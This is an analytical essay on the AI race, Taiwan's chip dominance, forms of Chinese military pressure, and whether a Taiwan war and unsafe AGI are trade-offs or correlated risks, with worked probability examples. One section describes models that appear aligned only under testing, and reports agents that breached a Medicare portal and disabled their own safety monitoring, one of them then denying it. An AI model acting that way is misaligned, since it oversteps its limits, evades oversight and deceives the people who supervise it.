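# Racing to AGI and the joint risk of a Taiwan war and unsafe AI

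## Taiwan, AI chips and the two dangers

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the south-eastern coast of China. China claims it as a province and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), a technology in which the United States and China are competing to lead. Two dangers come up repeatedly in debates about that competition. One is a Taiwan war, meaning armed conflict between China and Taiwan, with or without the United States. The other is that someone deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, before anyone knows how to control it.

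### Why advanced AI depends on Taiwan

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised processors running together for weeks or months, and answering users' requests takes more of the same hardware. Each processor needs three critical inputs, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. A logic die, a small piece of silicon cut from a wafer, does the calculating. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory keep data close to the die. Advanced packaging, usually a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), joins the die and memory on a common base so that data can pass between them fast enough. American companies such as Nvidia design these processors and hire Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make the dies and supply the CoWoS packaging.

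Published figures for Taiwan's share of chipmaking differ partly because they measure different things. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), but that market includes older and simpler chips as well as those AI needs. For advanced chips, Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of fabrication at roughly 90%, and Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, puts it above 90%. Both figures cover TSMC's production in all locations. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) instead gives Taiwan's share by location, reporting that about 90% of the most advanced logic chips are made there. The three figures near 90% are rounded and probably not independent, but they all point to extreme concentration.

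Packaging gets less attention than fabrication but may matter more. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Factories could in principle have made more AI dies by making fewer for phones and laptops, but there was almost no packaging capacity left to take from other products, even though CoWoS capacity had grown from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later. If a factory outside Taiwan makes dies but cannot package them, its customers therefore still depend on Taiwan.

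AI companies depend on Taiwan for other parts of their systems as well as for chips. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system draws on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, as Sherry Hsiao notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. OpenAI turned to TSMC for its first in-house AI chip. Taiwan, in turn, depends on other countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Chinese companies supply almost all of the gallium and germanium that chipmakers use.

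### What Arizona can and cannot replace

Since 2020 TSMC has been building an alternative in Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC says the plan has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) lists 12 factories and packaging plants in it. As of December 2026, one of them makes chips. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) has the latest schedule for the chip factories, or fabs, and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) adds dates for installing equipment. The packaging dates come from Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) and, for a separate plant that the American company Amkor is building nearby, from Manufacturing Dive. In process names, a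 smaller number means a newer generation.

| Plant | Process | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm class | Volume production since late 2024 | GeekRadar |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building complete; volume production due in the second half of 2027 | GeekRadar |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Equipment due from September 2027; volume production by the end of the decade | Chen, GeekRadar |
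| Fourth fab | Not stated | Site preparation | Chen |
| Fifth fab | Not stated | Ground broken on 4 December 2026; no production date | GeekRadar |
| TSMC packaging plant | CoWoS and others | Early construction; TSMC aims to have it working before 2029 | Phoenix Business Journal |
| Amkor packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Production due in early 2028 | Manufacturing Dive |

The first fab makes dies for Nvidia's Blackwell, a leading AI processor. But those dies all still cross the Pacific for packaging, Tom's Hardware reports, and nobody makes high-bandwidth memory in the United States. The plants that should close these gaps will not start production before 2028. So for now the United States depends on Taiwan even for the chips made in Arizona. Some newer AI processors, such as Google's TPUv7, already use the 3 nm process, which the second fab has not yet started.

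It is less certain how far this will change by 2030. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in January 2029, a shift that Taiwan has called impossible. The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to hold around 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond even when every announced fab is complete, which would leave most of the rest in Taiwan. Hsiao doubts that the American plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage. Whether that is right depends on when that stage comes, but the packaging dates alone make Hsiao's view plausible if it comes before 2029.

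American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools since October 2022. Chinese regulators are now considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. A halt in Taiwan's output would therefore hurt American AI more directly than Chinese AI.

### The dispute over Taiwan and the forms a conflict could take

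The dispute over Taiwan dates from 1949, when the government of the Republic of China lost the Chinese civil war and retreated to the island, while the Communist Party founded the People's Republic on the mainland. The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, which became a democracy in the 1990s. Beijing nonetheless regards unification as a national task still to be completed, and a 2005 Chinese law provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if peaceful unification becomes impossible. Most people in Taiwan tell pollsters they would keep the present arrangement, with neither unification nor a declaration of independence.

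The United States has recognised the government in Beijing since 1979. It acknowledges the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China but does not endorse it, sells Taiwan weapons, and has traditionally refused to say whether it would fight for the island, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. Recent US signals conflict. Dobell (2026), in *What a Taiwan war would mean*, recalls that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, promised at a Singapore conference in 2025 to "fight and win" if deterrence failed, but avoided the subject at the same conference a year later except to answer a question about arms sales. Xi Jinping has been clearer, telling Donald Trump at their Beijing summit in May 2026 that mishandling Taiwan could bring the two countries into conflict.

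China could use force, or the threat of it, in several ways. In a quarantine, coast guard and customs vessels would stop and inspect ships bound for Taiwan, which Beijing could describe as enforcing Chinese domestic law. It could let some cargo through and hold up the rest, and other governments would have to decide whether to use force first. In a blockade, the navy and air force would close ports and airspace to most traffic, which is an act of war under international law. Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy, so a long blockade could shut the chip factories even if China never attacked them.

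An invasion would aim to take the island outright. Dobell summarises a scenario from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, in which China opens with air, missile and cyber strikes on Taiwan and on American bases in Japan and Guam, then lands troops by sea and air. China would want to win in about three days, while the United States would try to stretch the fighting into weeks. The US president would have to decide whether to strike missile bases on the Chinese mainland, at some risk of nuclear escalation. Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a Taiwan war at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output, and estimated that Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40%.

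These distinctions affect any estimate of the danger. A forecast of invasion leaves out a blockade, while a forecast of "conflict" may include a quarantine in which nobody dies. Two experts can therefore give very different percentages without disagreeing.

### What makes AGI unsafe

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, a slightly higher bar than the usual one. Superintelligence would be far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. It could follow soon after AGI, because an AI that does most cognitive work can also do AI research, and each generation could then help build the next. Rendall and colleagues see early signs of this in AI engineering, where AI coding agents already play a part. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts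 gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved much earlier, and many now expect AGI within a decade.

AGI is unsafe if its makers deploy it before they can ensure that it does what they intend and stays under human control. Researchers call this technical problem alignment. Misuse is a separate danger, because an AGI would be dangerous in the hands of a dictator even if its makers had solved alignment.

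Nobody has yet solved the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers don't write a model's goals as code but train it by rewarding outputs that evaluators like, and they only partly understand how the resulting system works internally. This training can produce a model that does the job or one that has only learned to appear to. Testing may not reveal the difference, since a capable model may recognise a test and behave well until it ends. When overseers can't check a system's work themselves, their approval is weak evidence that the work is sound. Engineers usually repair ordinary software after it fails, but that approach breaks down when a system can resist the repair.

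Current AI systems already fail in ways that resemble a loss of control on a small scale. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In October OpenAI disclosed that two agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). None of these incidents was the loss of control that worries Rendall and colleagues, in which humans could no longer overrule a system at all. OpenAI thought the two agents might merely have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation for their behaviour.

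### The race in late 2026

For a state, racing means trying to reach AGI before a rival does and accepting less caution to do so. Politicians and advisers in Washington openly use the language of racing. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" while promising to remove regulation that slows American companies.

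The United States leads China in AI, but Hsiao writes that the lead is generally believed to be months, not years, and it has appeared to narrow since May 2026. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose performance and low price unsettled both Washington and Wall Street. American critics accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they are right, part of China's progress depends on American progress and could not easily overtake it. The lead is also hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Comparisons of released models also leave out anything the laboratories have kept private.

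Whether China is racing to AGI is disputed. Rendall and colleagues conclude that it does not yet appear determined to do so. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, also doubts that it is racing. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, argues that the companies behind China's most advanced models are civilian, have little or no connection with the military and concentrate on civilian uses. But some of those companies, including DeepSeek, say that AGI is their goal, and the Chinese state is spending heavily on a chip industry that could support it.

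Much of this disagreement comes from failing to distinguish companies from governments. Chinese laboratories plainly compete at the frontier, but that doesn't show that the Communist Party leadership has a policy of reaching AGI first at the expense of caution. The doubters seem to have the better case on that narrower point, though they rely on public evidence, which would not reveal a secret programme. Triolo was also writing in 2025, before Kimi K3, and even then warned that talk of an arms race was becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chinese leaders who don't want to race might start if they became convinced that the United States was about to win. But the two governments agreed in May 2026 that AI safety measures matter, so the outcome is not settled.

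The United States may give up a lead that helps deter China if it slows down for safety, but speeding up may alarm Beijing and leave American engineers less time to make AGI safe. Does accepting more of one danger reduce the other, or does the race increase both?

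## The view that war and unsafe AGI are alternatives

Some people who treat a Taiwan war and unsafe AGI as alternatives mean that a war would stop AGI, so the world will get at most one of the two. Others mean that governments have to choose which danger to accept, because anything that reduces one increases the other.

### Two meanings of "alternatives"

Two outcomes exclude each other if they can't both happen. A policy trades them against each other if it makes one less likely and the other more likely. Neither relationship implies the other. A sailor can't both drown and burn to death, but a better-built ship makes both deaths less likely. Blood thinners lower a patient's risk of stroke but raise the risk of dangerous bleeding, and a patient who takes them can still have both.

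If war and AGI exclude each other, a trade-off can arise in one narrow way, because preventing war removes an obstacle to AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is certain to arrive by some date in peacetime and certain not to arrive if there is a war. Cutting the chance of war from 40% to 20% then raises the chance of AGI from 60% to 80%. But the danger is unsafe AGI. If the same policy also gave engineers more time, and so cut the chance that AGI is unsafe from a half to a third, the chance of unsafe AGI would fall from 30% to about 27%, so both dangers would shrink even though war and AGI exclude each other.

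So showing that a war would stop AGI doesn't show that keeping the peace makes unsafe AGI more likely. Of the three arguments that follow, only the derailment argument relies on war and unsafe AGI excluding each other. The other two are claims about the effects of policies.

### War as the lesser evil

One argument accepts a greater risk of war in order to avoid something worse, which might be an AGI that nobody controls or a superintelligence under a hostile government. In its strongest form it has four premises:

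1. Some outcomes of AI development, such as a permanent loss of human control or a permanent dictatorship, would be worse than a war over Taiwan.
2. Certain measures would make those outcomes less likely but would also make war more likely.
3. No other measure would reduce the AI danger as much without adding to the risk of war.
4. The expected harm that these measures prevent is greater than the expected harm that they add.

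If all four hold, governments should take the measures and accept the extra risk of war. One candidate measure is threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes as a form of deterrence. Governments have made comparable choices before. As Rendall and colleagues note, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a state might do so again if the alternative were a rival with a decisive advantage.

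In terms of expected harm, a measure that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points but raises the chance of war by 10 is worth taking only if the catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as the war. Most people who take human extinction seriously think it would be far more than five times as bad, so this condition will rarely stop them from supporting such a measure. The argument then depends on the 2-point reduction, which nobody knows how to measure, and on the claim that nothing safer would work as well, which is hard to establish.

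The same reasoning can also lead officials to accept the danger from AI itself. During the Cold War, the slogan "better dead than Red" ranked defeat by communism as worse than nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race could similarly tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed unacceptable, believing that their choice was to "risk omnicide or lose". They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist who would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times higher than Compton's limit.

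The risk grows when several countries make the same bet. If two states each run an independent 10% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With three states it is 27%. Each government might think its own gamble reasonable compared with losing, even though a loss of control anywhere could destroy all of them. An official who ranks defeat below every other outcome can therefore end up accepting more risk of both war and unsafe AGI, rather than trading one risk for the other.

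### War as the end of AGI development

A different argument says that the war itself would remove the AI danger:

1. Building AGI takes very large numbers of advanced chips, and most of them come from Taiwan.
2. A war over Taiwan would cut off that supply for years.
3. Factories elsewhere could not replace it in time.
4. Nothing else about the war would speed up AI enough to make up for the missing chips.

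If the war happened, AGI would therefore not be built, at least for a long time. The fourth premise is the most doubtful, since governments at war might spend heavily on AI, but the other three have considerable support.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on this argument. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who was an engineer at OpenAI, wrote the forecast for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour. This is a higher bar than the usual one for AGI because it includes physical work, which requires cheap robots.

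They split the question into ten steps and multiplied the probabilities. The chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given". The right-hand column below shows what is left after each multiplication.

| Step, by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
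|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
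| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline at about 75%. Multiplying these two guesses gives a 30% chance that war derails AGI, and so a 70% chance that it doesn't. Most of the 40% comes from Taiwan. The forecasts they collected implied a 36% to 71% chance of a Chinese attack over 15 years, but they leaned towards about 30%, plus about 10% for a global war. They then raised their combined estimate because they expected progress towards AGI to make war more likely by threatening the power and exports of countries left behind.

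They expect a long delay for reasons beyond the destruction of factories. Even if China took Taiwan quickly and without bloodshed, sanctions could stop the trade in chips and the materials needed to make them. They quote Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who said an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. Owners, employees or either army might sabotage the plants. Governments could also draft AI researchers or take over chips for the war effort.

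But under the same numbers, war and AGI can both happen. Of 100 hypothetical worlds in which transformative AGI would arrive by 2043 if there were no war, 40 have a severe war. AGI misses the deadline in 30 of those and still meets it in the other 10. So AGI arrives on time in 70 worlds, and one in seven of these has also had a severe war. Some of the 30 delayed worlds will get AGI later, so they will have had both too. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended the deadline to 2100, they raised their estimate of the chance that war would not derail AGI to 90%, since even a delay of decades would leave time to finish.

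A delay also matters less if AGI was going to arrive early. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would come in the last few years before that deadline, when even a short interruption would be enough to miss it. If AGI were due in 2031, a five-year delay from a war would push it to 2036, still seven years before the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised readers who expected AGI within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimate of the odds of derailment. Many more people now expect AGI that soon. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that even 2043 now feels late, and 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* reports that many experts began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026.

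The high bar also excludes systems that are far too expensive to replace ordinary workers but could still be unsafe AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set aside scenarios in which a superintelligence does one exceptional thing, such as designing a weapon, because its running costs would hardly matter in them. A war might delay cheap robot labour until the 2050s without preventing unsafe AGI of this kind.

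Critics mostly objected to multiplying the probabilities, because several of the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Cheap computation and a huge expansion of chip production, for example, share many causes, so if one happens, the other probably will too. Each probability must therefore be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, though the steps don't have to be independent. Such probabilities are hard to estimate because they require imagining a world in which several unlikely things have already happened. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the resulting error the multiple-stage fallacy, which can make almost anything look improbable if it is divided into enough stages.

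Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this. They cite the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by treating it as six successive coin tosses. They agree that Silver probably made this mistake, but say they didn't. Their 46% estimate for chips and power would have been much lower if they hadn't assumed success in the earlier steps, and they adjusted the risk of war for the same reason. They also point out that their ten-step framework gives 41% for 2100, so it doesn't always produce a tiny number.

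This defence is weaker for war than for chips. A world that had massively expanded chip production would probably have many more factories outside Taiwan, so losing the island would do less damage. When a critic raised this, Sanders granted that the derailment estimate might rely too heavily on where chips are made today. The framework is also lopsided, because all five of its disruptions delay AGI. The same critic added three surprises that would speed it up, at 5% each, and the total rose from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders said it was reasonable to include them.

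We can learn little about Taiwan from the headline figure, because the total would rise only from 0.4% to about 0.6% if war had no chance of derailing progress. The relevant figure for the either/or view is the 75% chance that a severe war causes a long enough delay. Two people who said they were not experts in war made this estimate, for one deadline and a demanding kind of AGI. It gives some support to the claim that war would slow AI down, but much less to the claim that war would prevent unsafe AGI.

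### AI danger as the price of peace

The remaining argument runs in the opposite direction to the lesser-evil argument, accepting more AI danger in order to avoid war:

1. An American lead in AI, and the military strength that comes with it, helps deter China from attacking Taiwan.
2. Slowing AI development for the sake of safety would shrink that lead.
3. A smaller lead would make an attack more likely.
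4. Developing AI quickly enough to keep the lead leaves less time to make AGI safe.

If this is right, Washington can't reduce one danger without adding to the other. The argument appeals to people who think weakness invites aggression. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, makes the general case for deterring a war over Taiwan. In *The Stormy Seas of a Major Test*, Pottinger (2024) cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as evidence that deterrence would have been far cheaper than war. His case is not about AI, however, and applying it to AI requires the further assumption that a lead in AI deters aggression.

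An American lead in AI would not necessarily deter China from attacking Taiwan. Strength deters attackers who can see it and expect to face it in battle. Chinese planners might not notice a lead of only a few months, or might doubt that American forces could turn it into usable weapons in time. If they did notice it and believed it was about to become decisive, they might see a reason to attack sooner. A lead could plausibly deter an attack under some conditions and provoke one under others, so anyone who argues that it would deter China needs to specify which conditions hold.

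The claim that slowing down shrinks the US lead over China holds if the United States slows down alone, but not if both countries slow down by similar amounts. A deal to slow down together might not work, though, which is a serious objection to relying on one.

The best-known case for an American lead doesn't quite fit this argument either. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead would give the United States room to slow down at critical moments and make AI safe. On that view, a lead reduces the danger from both AI and China, so nobody has to give up safety for peace. Aschenbrenner may be wrong about what a lead would do, but someone who favours racing for this reason does not see war and unsafe AGI as alternatives.

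### Trading one risk for another, or lowering both

Regulators faced this kind of problem long before AI. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener examined cases in which reducing one risk creates or increases another. They called the risk a measure is meant to reduce the "target risk" and the one it creates or increases the "countervailing risk." For example, chlorine in drinking water kills microbes but can form chemicals that may cause cancer. Lighter cars burn less fuel but may protect passengers less well in a crash. A regulator who considers only the target risk will overrate such measures.

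In a later paper, Wiener compared the problem to iatrogenesis, the harm that medical treatment itself causes. Doctors have more or less accepted iatrogenesis and work to manage it. Just as they keep treating patients despite the side effects of drugs, governments should keep reducing risks despite risk–risk trade-offs, counting both the risks a policy reduces and the risks it increases.

Graham and Wiener also asked who bears each risk. They used the term risk transformation for a measure that replaces a danger to one group with a different danger to another. The lesser-evil argument involves something like this. A loss of control over AI could harm everyone, but a Taiwan war would first and most severely harm the people who live there, who have no vote in Washington or Beijing. Adding up expected harm across the world doesn't account for whether they would accept the exchange. The price-of-peace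 argument shifts risk the other way, because hurrying AI to keep Taiwan safer would endanger people in countries that have no part in the dispute.

Some measures lower several risks at once instead of trading one for another. Graham and Wiener called these risk-superior options, and advised regulators to look for them before accepting a trade-off. For example, replacing a coal-fired power station with wind or solar power reduces both air pollution and carbon emissions. Applied to AI, this advice puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that nothing safer would work as well.

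One obvious option is a slowdown by both countries, which could give engineers more time to make AGI safe while leaving the military balance roughly where it was. The main difficulty, as Rendall and colleagues point out, is whether each side could verify the other's compliance and would accept the monitoring this required. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if broader agreements fail, because whoever deploys superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it.

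Even if the trade-off between war and unsafe AGI is real, a government may not face it yet. Once it has taken every easy precaution against both dangers, it can reduce one only by accepting more of the other, but until then it can still reduce both.

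## What it means for the two risks to be correlated

People who think that racing raises both dangers sometimes say that a Taiwan war and unsafe AGI are correlated. This can mean that one policy makes both more likely, or that, whatever the policy, each is more likely in worlds where the other happens. Either claim can be true when the other is false.

### Joint and conditional probability

Suppose the deadline is the end of 2040 and a blockade of Taiwan counts as war. By then the world will have had both a war and unsafe AGI, only a war, only unsafe AGI, or neither. The table gives each outcome an invented probability. The other numbers in this section are also invented unless they come from a named source.

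| | Unsafe AGI | No unsafe AGI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| No war | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The joint probability, the chance that both happen, is 0.04. Adding across the top row gives the overall chance of war, 0.15, and adding down the first column gives the overall chance of unsafe AGI, 0.20.

The conditional probability of unsafe AGI given a war is the share of worlds with a war that also have unsafe AGI. Out of 100 worlds, 15 have a war, and 4 of those 15 also have unsafe AGI, which is about 27%. Of the 85 worlds without a war, 16 have unsafe AGI, or about 19%. An observer who learned only that a war had broken out should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of unsafe AGI from 20% to 27%. The chance of war given unsafe AGI is a different number, 4 in 20, or 20%.

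Two events are independent if learning about one doesn't change the chance of the other. In that case, multiplying the two overall chances gives the joint probability, which here would be 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. The table has 0.04, so the two dangers are positively dependent. Statisticians often summarise dependence with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for independent events:

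(0.04 − 0.03) / √(0.15 × 0.85 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 0.07

A coefficient of 0.07 looks negligible, but double disasters are a third more common in this table than they would be under independence.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) multiplies conditional probabilities, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did, to find the chance of an AI catastrophe that also ends in human extinction or something comparably permanent. It points out that anyone who thinks the catastrophe led to the permanent outcome has to explain how. The same applies to the 4% here, which includes worlds in which a war in 2030 pushes a government to deploy AGI too early, worlds in which an unrelated company does so in 2039, and worlds in which the AGI came before the war.

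### Shared effect and dependence

A policy has a shared effect if, compared with another policy, it raises the probability of both dangers or lowers both. The dangers are dependent if, under a single policy, one is more or less likely when the other occurs.

A policy can greatly change both risks even if, under any given policy, the risks are independent of each other. Suppose the probability of war is 0.25 and the probability of unsafe AGI is 0.30 if the United States and China race, but only 0.05 and 0.10 if they hold back. Suppose also that the two risks are independent under either policy. Racing then makes war five times as likely and unsafe AGI three times as likely. But if we already know that the countries are racing, the outbreak of a war doesn't change the probability of unsafe AGI, which stays at 0.30.

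The two risks can also be correlated even when a policy lowers one and raises the other. Suppose the US Congress moves money from AI safety research to Taiwan's defence, making war less likely and unsafe AGI more likely. If a war broke out anyway, governments might rush out AI systems that they would otherwise have tested for longer. Unsafe AGI would then still be more likely with a war than without one.

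The argument that war would derail AGI implies that the two risks are negatively dependent, meaning that a war would make unsafe AI less likely. The other arguments for treating the two dangers as alternatives are about the effects of policies.

### Where dependence comes from

One source is a common cause. Snow closes schools and grounds planes, so the two tend to happen on the same days, although reopening the schools would not get a plane off the ground. Mutual fear between Washington and Beijing could work in a similar way, making each government readier to fight and less willing to wait for safety tests. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, looked for factors of this kind while studying how smaller wars might lead to great-power war, catastrophic terrorism or loss of control over AI. Five recurred across the pathways they examined:

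- the quality of the information that decision-makers have
- the time they have in which to decide
- how threatened the great powers feel
- how widely dangerous capabilities spread
- how far international norms erode

They consider these factors the most important to study and act on, because a change in one could affect several dangers. Their paper identifies possible common causes but doesn't measure how strongly any of them would link a Taiwan war to unsafe AGI.

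The two risks can also be dependent because one event can cause or prevent the other. A war might lead governments to drop safety checks, or it might destroy the chip factories that AGI would need. An AI system that escaped control might set off a war. These effects can run in opposite directions, so the overall dependence is their net effect.

The two risks can also be correlated because of what we don't know. How tense the race is depends partly on what Chinese leaders privately intend, which may already be settled even though outsiders can't see it. If a leaked document showed that Beijing had a secret crash programme to build AGI, an American analyst would raise their estimates of both risks, although nothing in China had changed. Toby Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* uses climate change to distinguish between changing a risk and learning more about it. Humanity lowered the risk of extreme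 warming by emitting less carbon than it otherwise would have. Separately, scientists narrowed their estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon, and so learned that part of the risk had never been as high as they feared.

Evidence can also move two estimates in opposite directions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the example of learning that an AI takeover isn't realistic, which may raise the probability that people misuse AGI catastrophically. That makes sense, since an AGI that reliably obeys its owners is more useful to owners who want to do harm.

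These sources of correlation can all produce the same two-by-two table, but they call for different remedies. If mutual fear drives both dangers, reducing the fear makes both less likely, while preventing a war by some other means does not make unsafe AGI less likely. If war itself makes unsafe AGI more likely, preventing the war reduces both risks. If the correlation comes only from forecasters' ignorance, better information will improve the forecasts but won't reduce either risk.

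### A race that turns out tense or mild

The numbers in the two-by-two table come from a simple model in which a race is equally likely to be tense or mild. War and unsafe AGI are both more likely in a tense race, but within each kind of race they are independent.

| | War | Unsafe AGI | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense race | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Mild race | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.145 |
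| Average | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

In each of the first two rows, the chance of both is the chance of war times the chance of unsafe AGI. The bottom row averages the two kinds of race, and there the same multiplication gives 0.03, but the true figure is 0.04. A forecaster who estimated the two risks separately and multiplied them would underestimate the chance of both by a quarter.

In this model, war and unsafe AGI are correlated because a tense race makes both more likely. Neither causes the other, but a war is evidence that the race was tense. Out of 200 worlds, 100 have a tense race and 25 of those have a war, while only 5 of the 100 worlds with a mild race have one. So 25 of the 30 wars, or 83%, happen in tense races, where unsafe AGI is three times as likely as in mild ones. For someone who already knew which kind of race it was, learning that a war had happened wouldn't change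 the probability of unsafe AGI.

Dependence also makes it slightly more likely that the world escapes both dangers. If war and unsafe AGI were independent with the same overall chances, the probability of at least one would be 0.15 + 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.32. In the tense-or-mild model it is 0.15 + 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.31. Out of 100 worlds, both calculations give 15 wars and 20 cases of unsafe AGI, for a total of 35 disasters. These disasters affect 32 worlds under independence, where 3 worlds have both, and 31 in the tense-or-mild model, where 4 do.

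That result holds only if the two overall chances stay fixed, and racing would probably change them. Suppose racing raises the chance of a tense race from 50% to 80%. The chance of war then rises from 15% to 21%, that of unsafe AGI from 20% to 26%, and that of both from 4% to about 6%. The chance of at least one disaster rises from 31% to about 41%. In this model, racing adds about ten percentage points to that chance by making both dangers more likely, while allowing for dependence took away only one. If racing makes both dangers much more likely, the case for worrying about it is strong even if the dependence between them is weak.

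They may have a case even if the dependence is negative, as it is when war rules out AGI completely. Suppose war only halves the chance of unsafe AGI, because it destroys chip factories. The overall chance of unsafe AGI falls to 18%, and the joint probability falls to 2%, below the 2.7% given by multiplying the overall chances of war and unsafe AGI. Unsafe AGI is then less likely with a war (13%) than without one (19%). But both risks are higher in a tense race than in a mild one, with a 25% chance of war against 5%, and a 26% chance of unsafe AGI against 10%.

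### How far the joint probability can vary

The overall chances of two events limit their joint probability but don't determine it. For any two events A and B:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper limit holds because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit is above zero only when the two chances add up to more than 1. Events with chances of 0.6 and 0.7, for example, must happen together at least 0.3 of the time, because their chances add up to 1.3. The chances of war (0.15) and unsafe AGI (0.20) add up to only 0.35, so their joint probability could be anything from 0 to 0.15. It is 0 if no world has both, and 0.15 if every world with a war also has unsafe AGI.

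The tense-or-mild model stays near the bottom of that range. With two equally likely kinds of race, dependence raises the joint probability by a quarter of the product of the two differences in risk, which here is ¼ × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.01. Even if a mild race carried no danger and a tense one carried a 0.30 chance of war and a 0.40 chance of unsafe AGI, the joint probability would be only 0.06. A joint probability close to 0.15 would require a tense race that is rarer and far more dangerous, or a war that leads directly to unsafe AGI.

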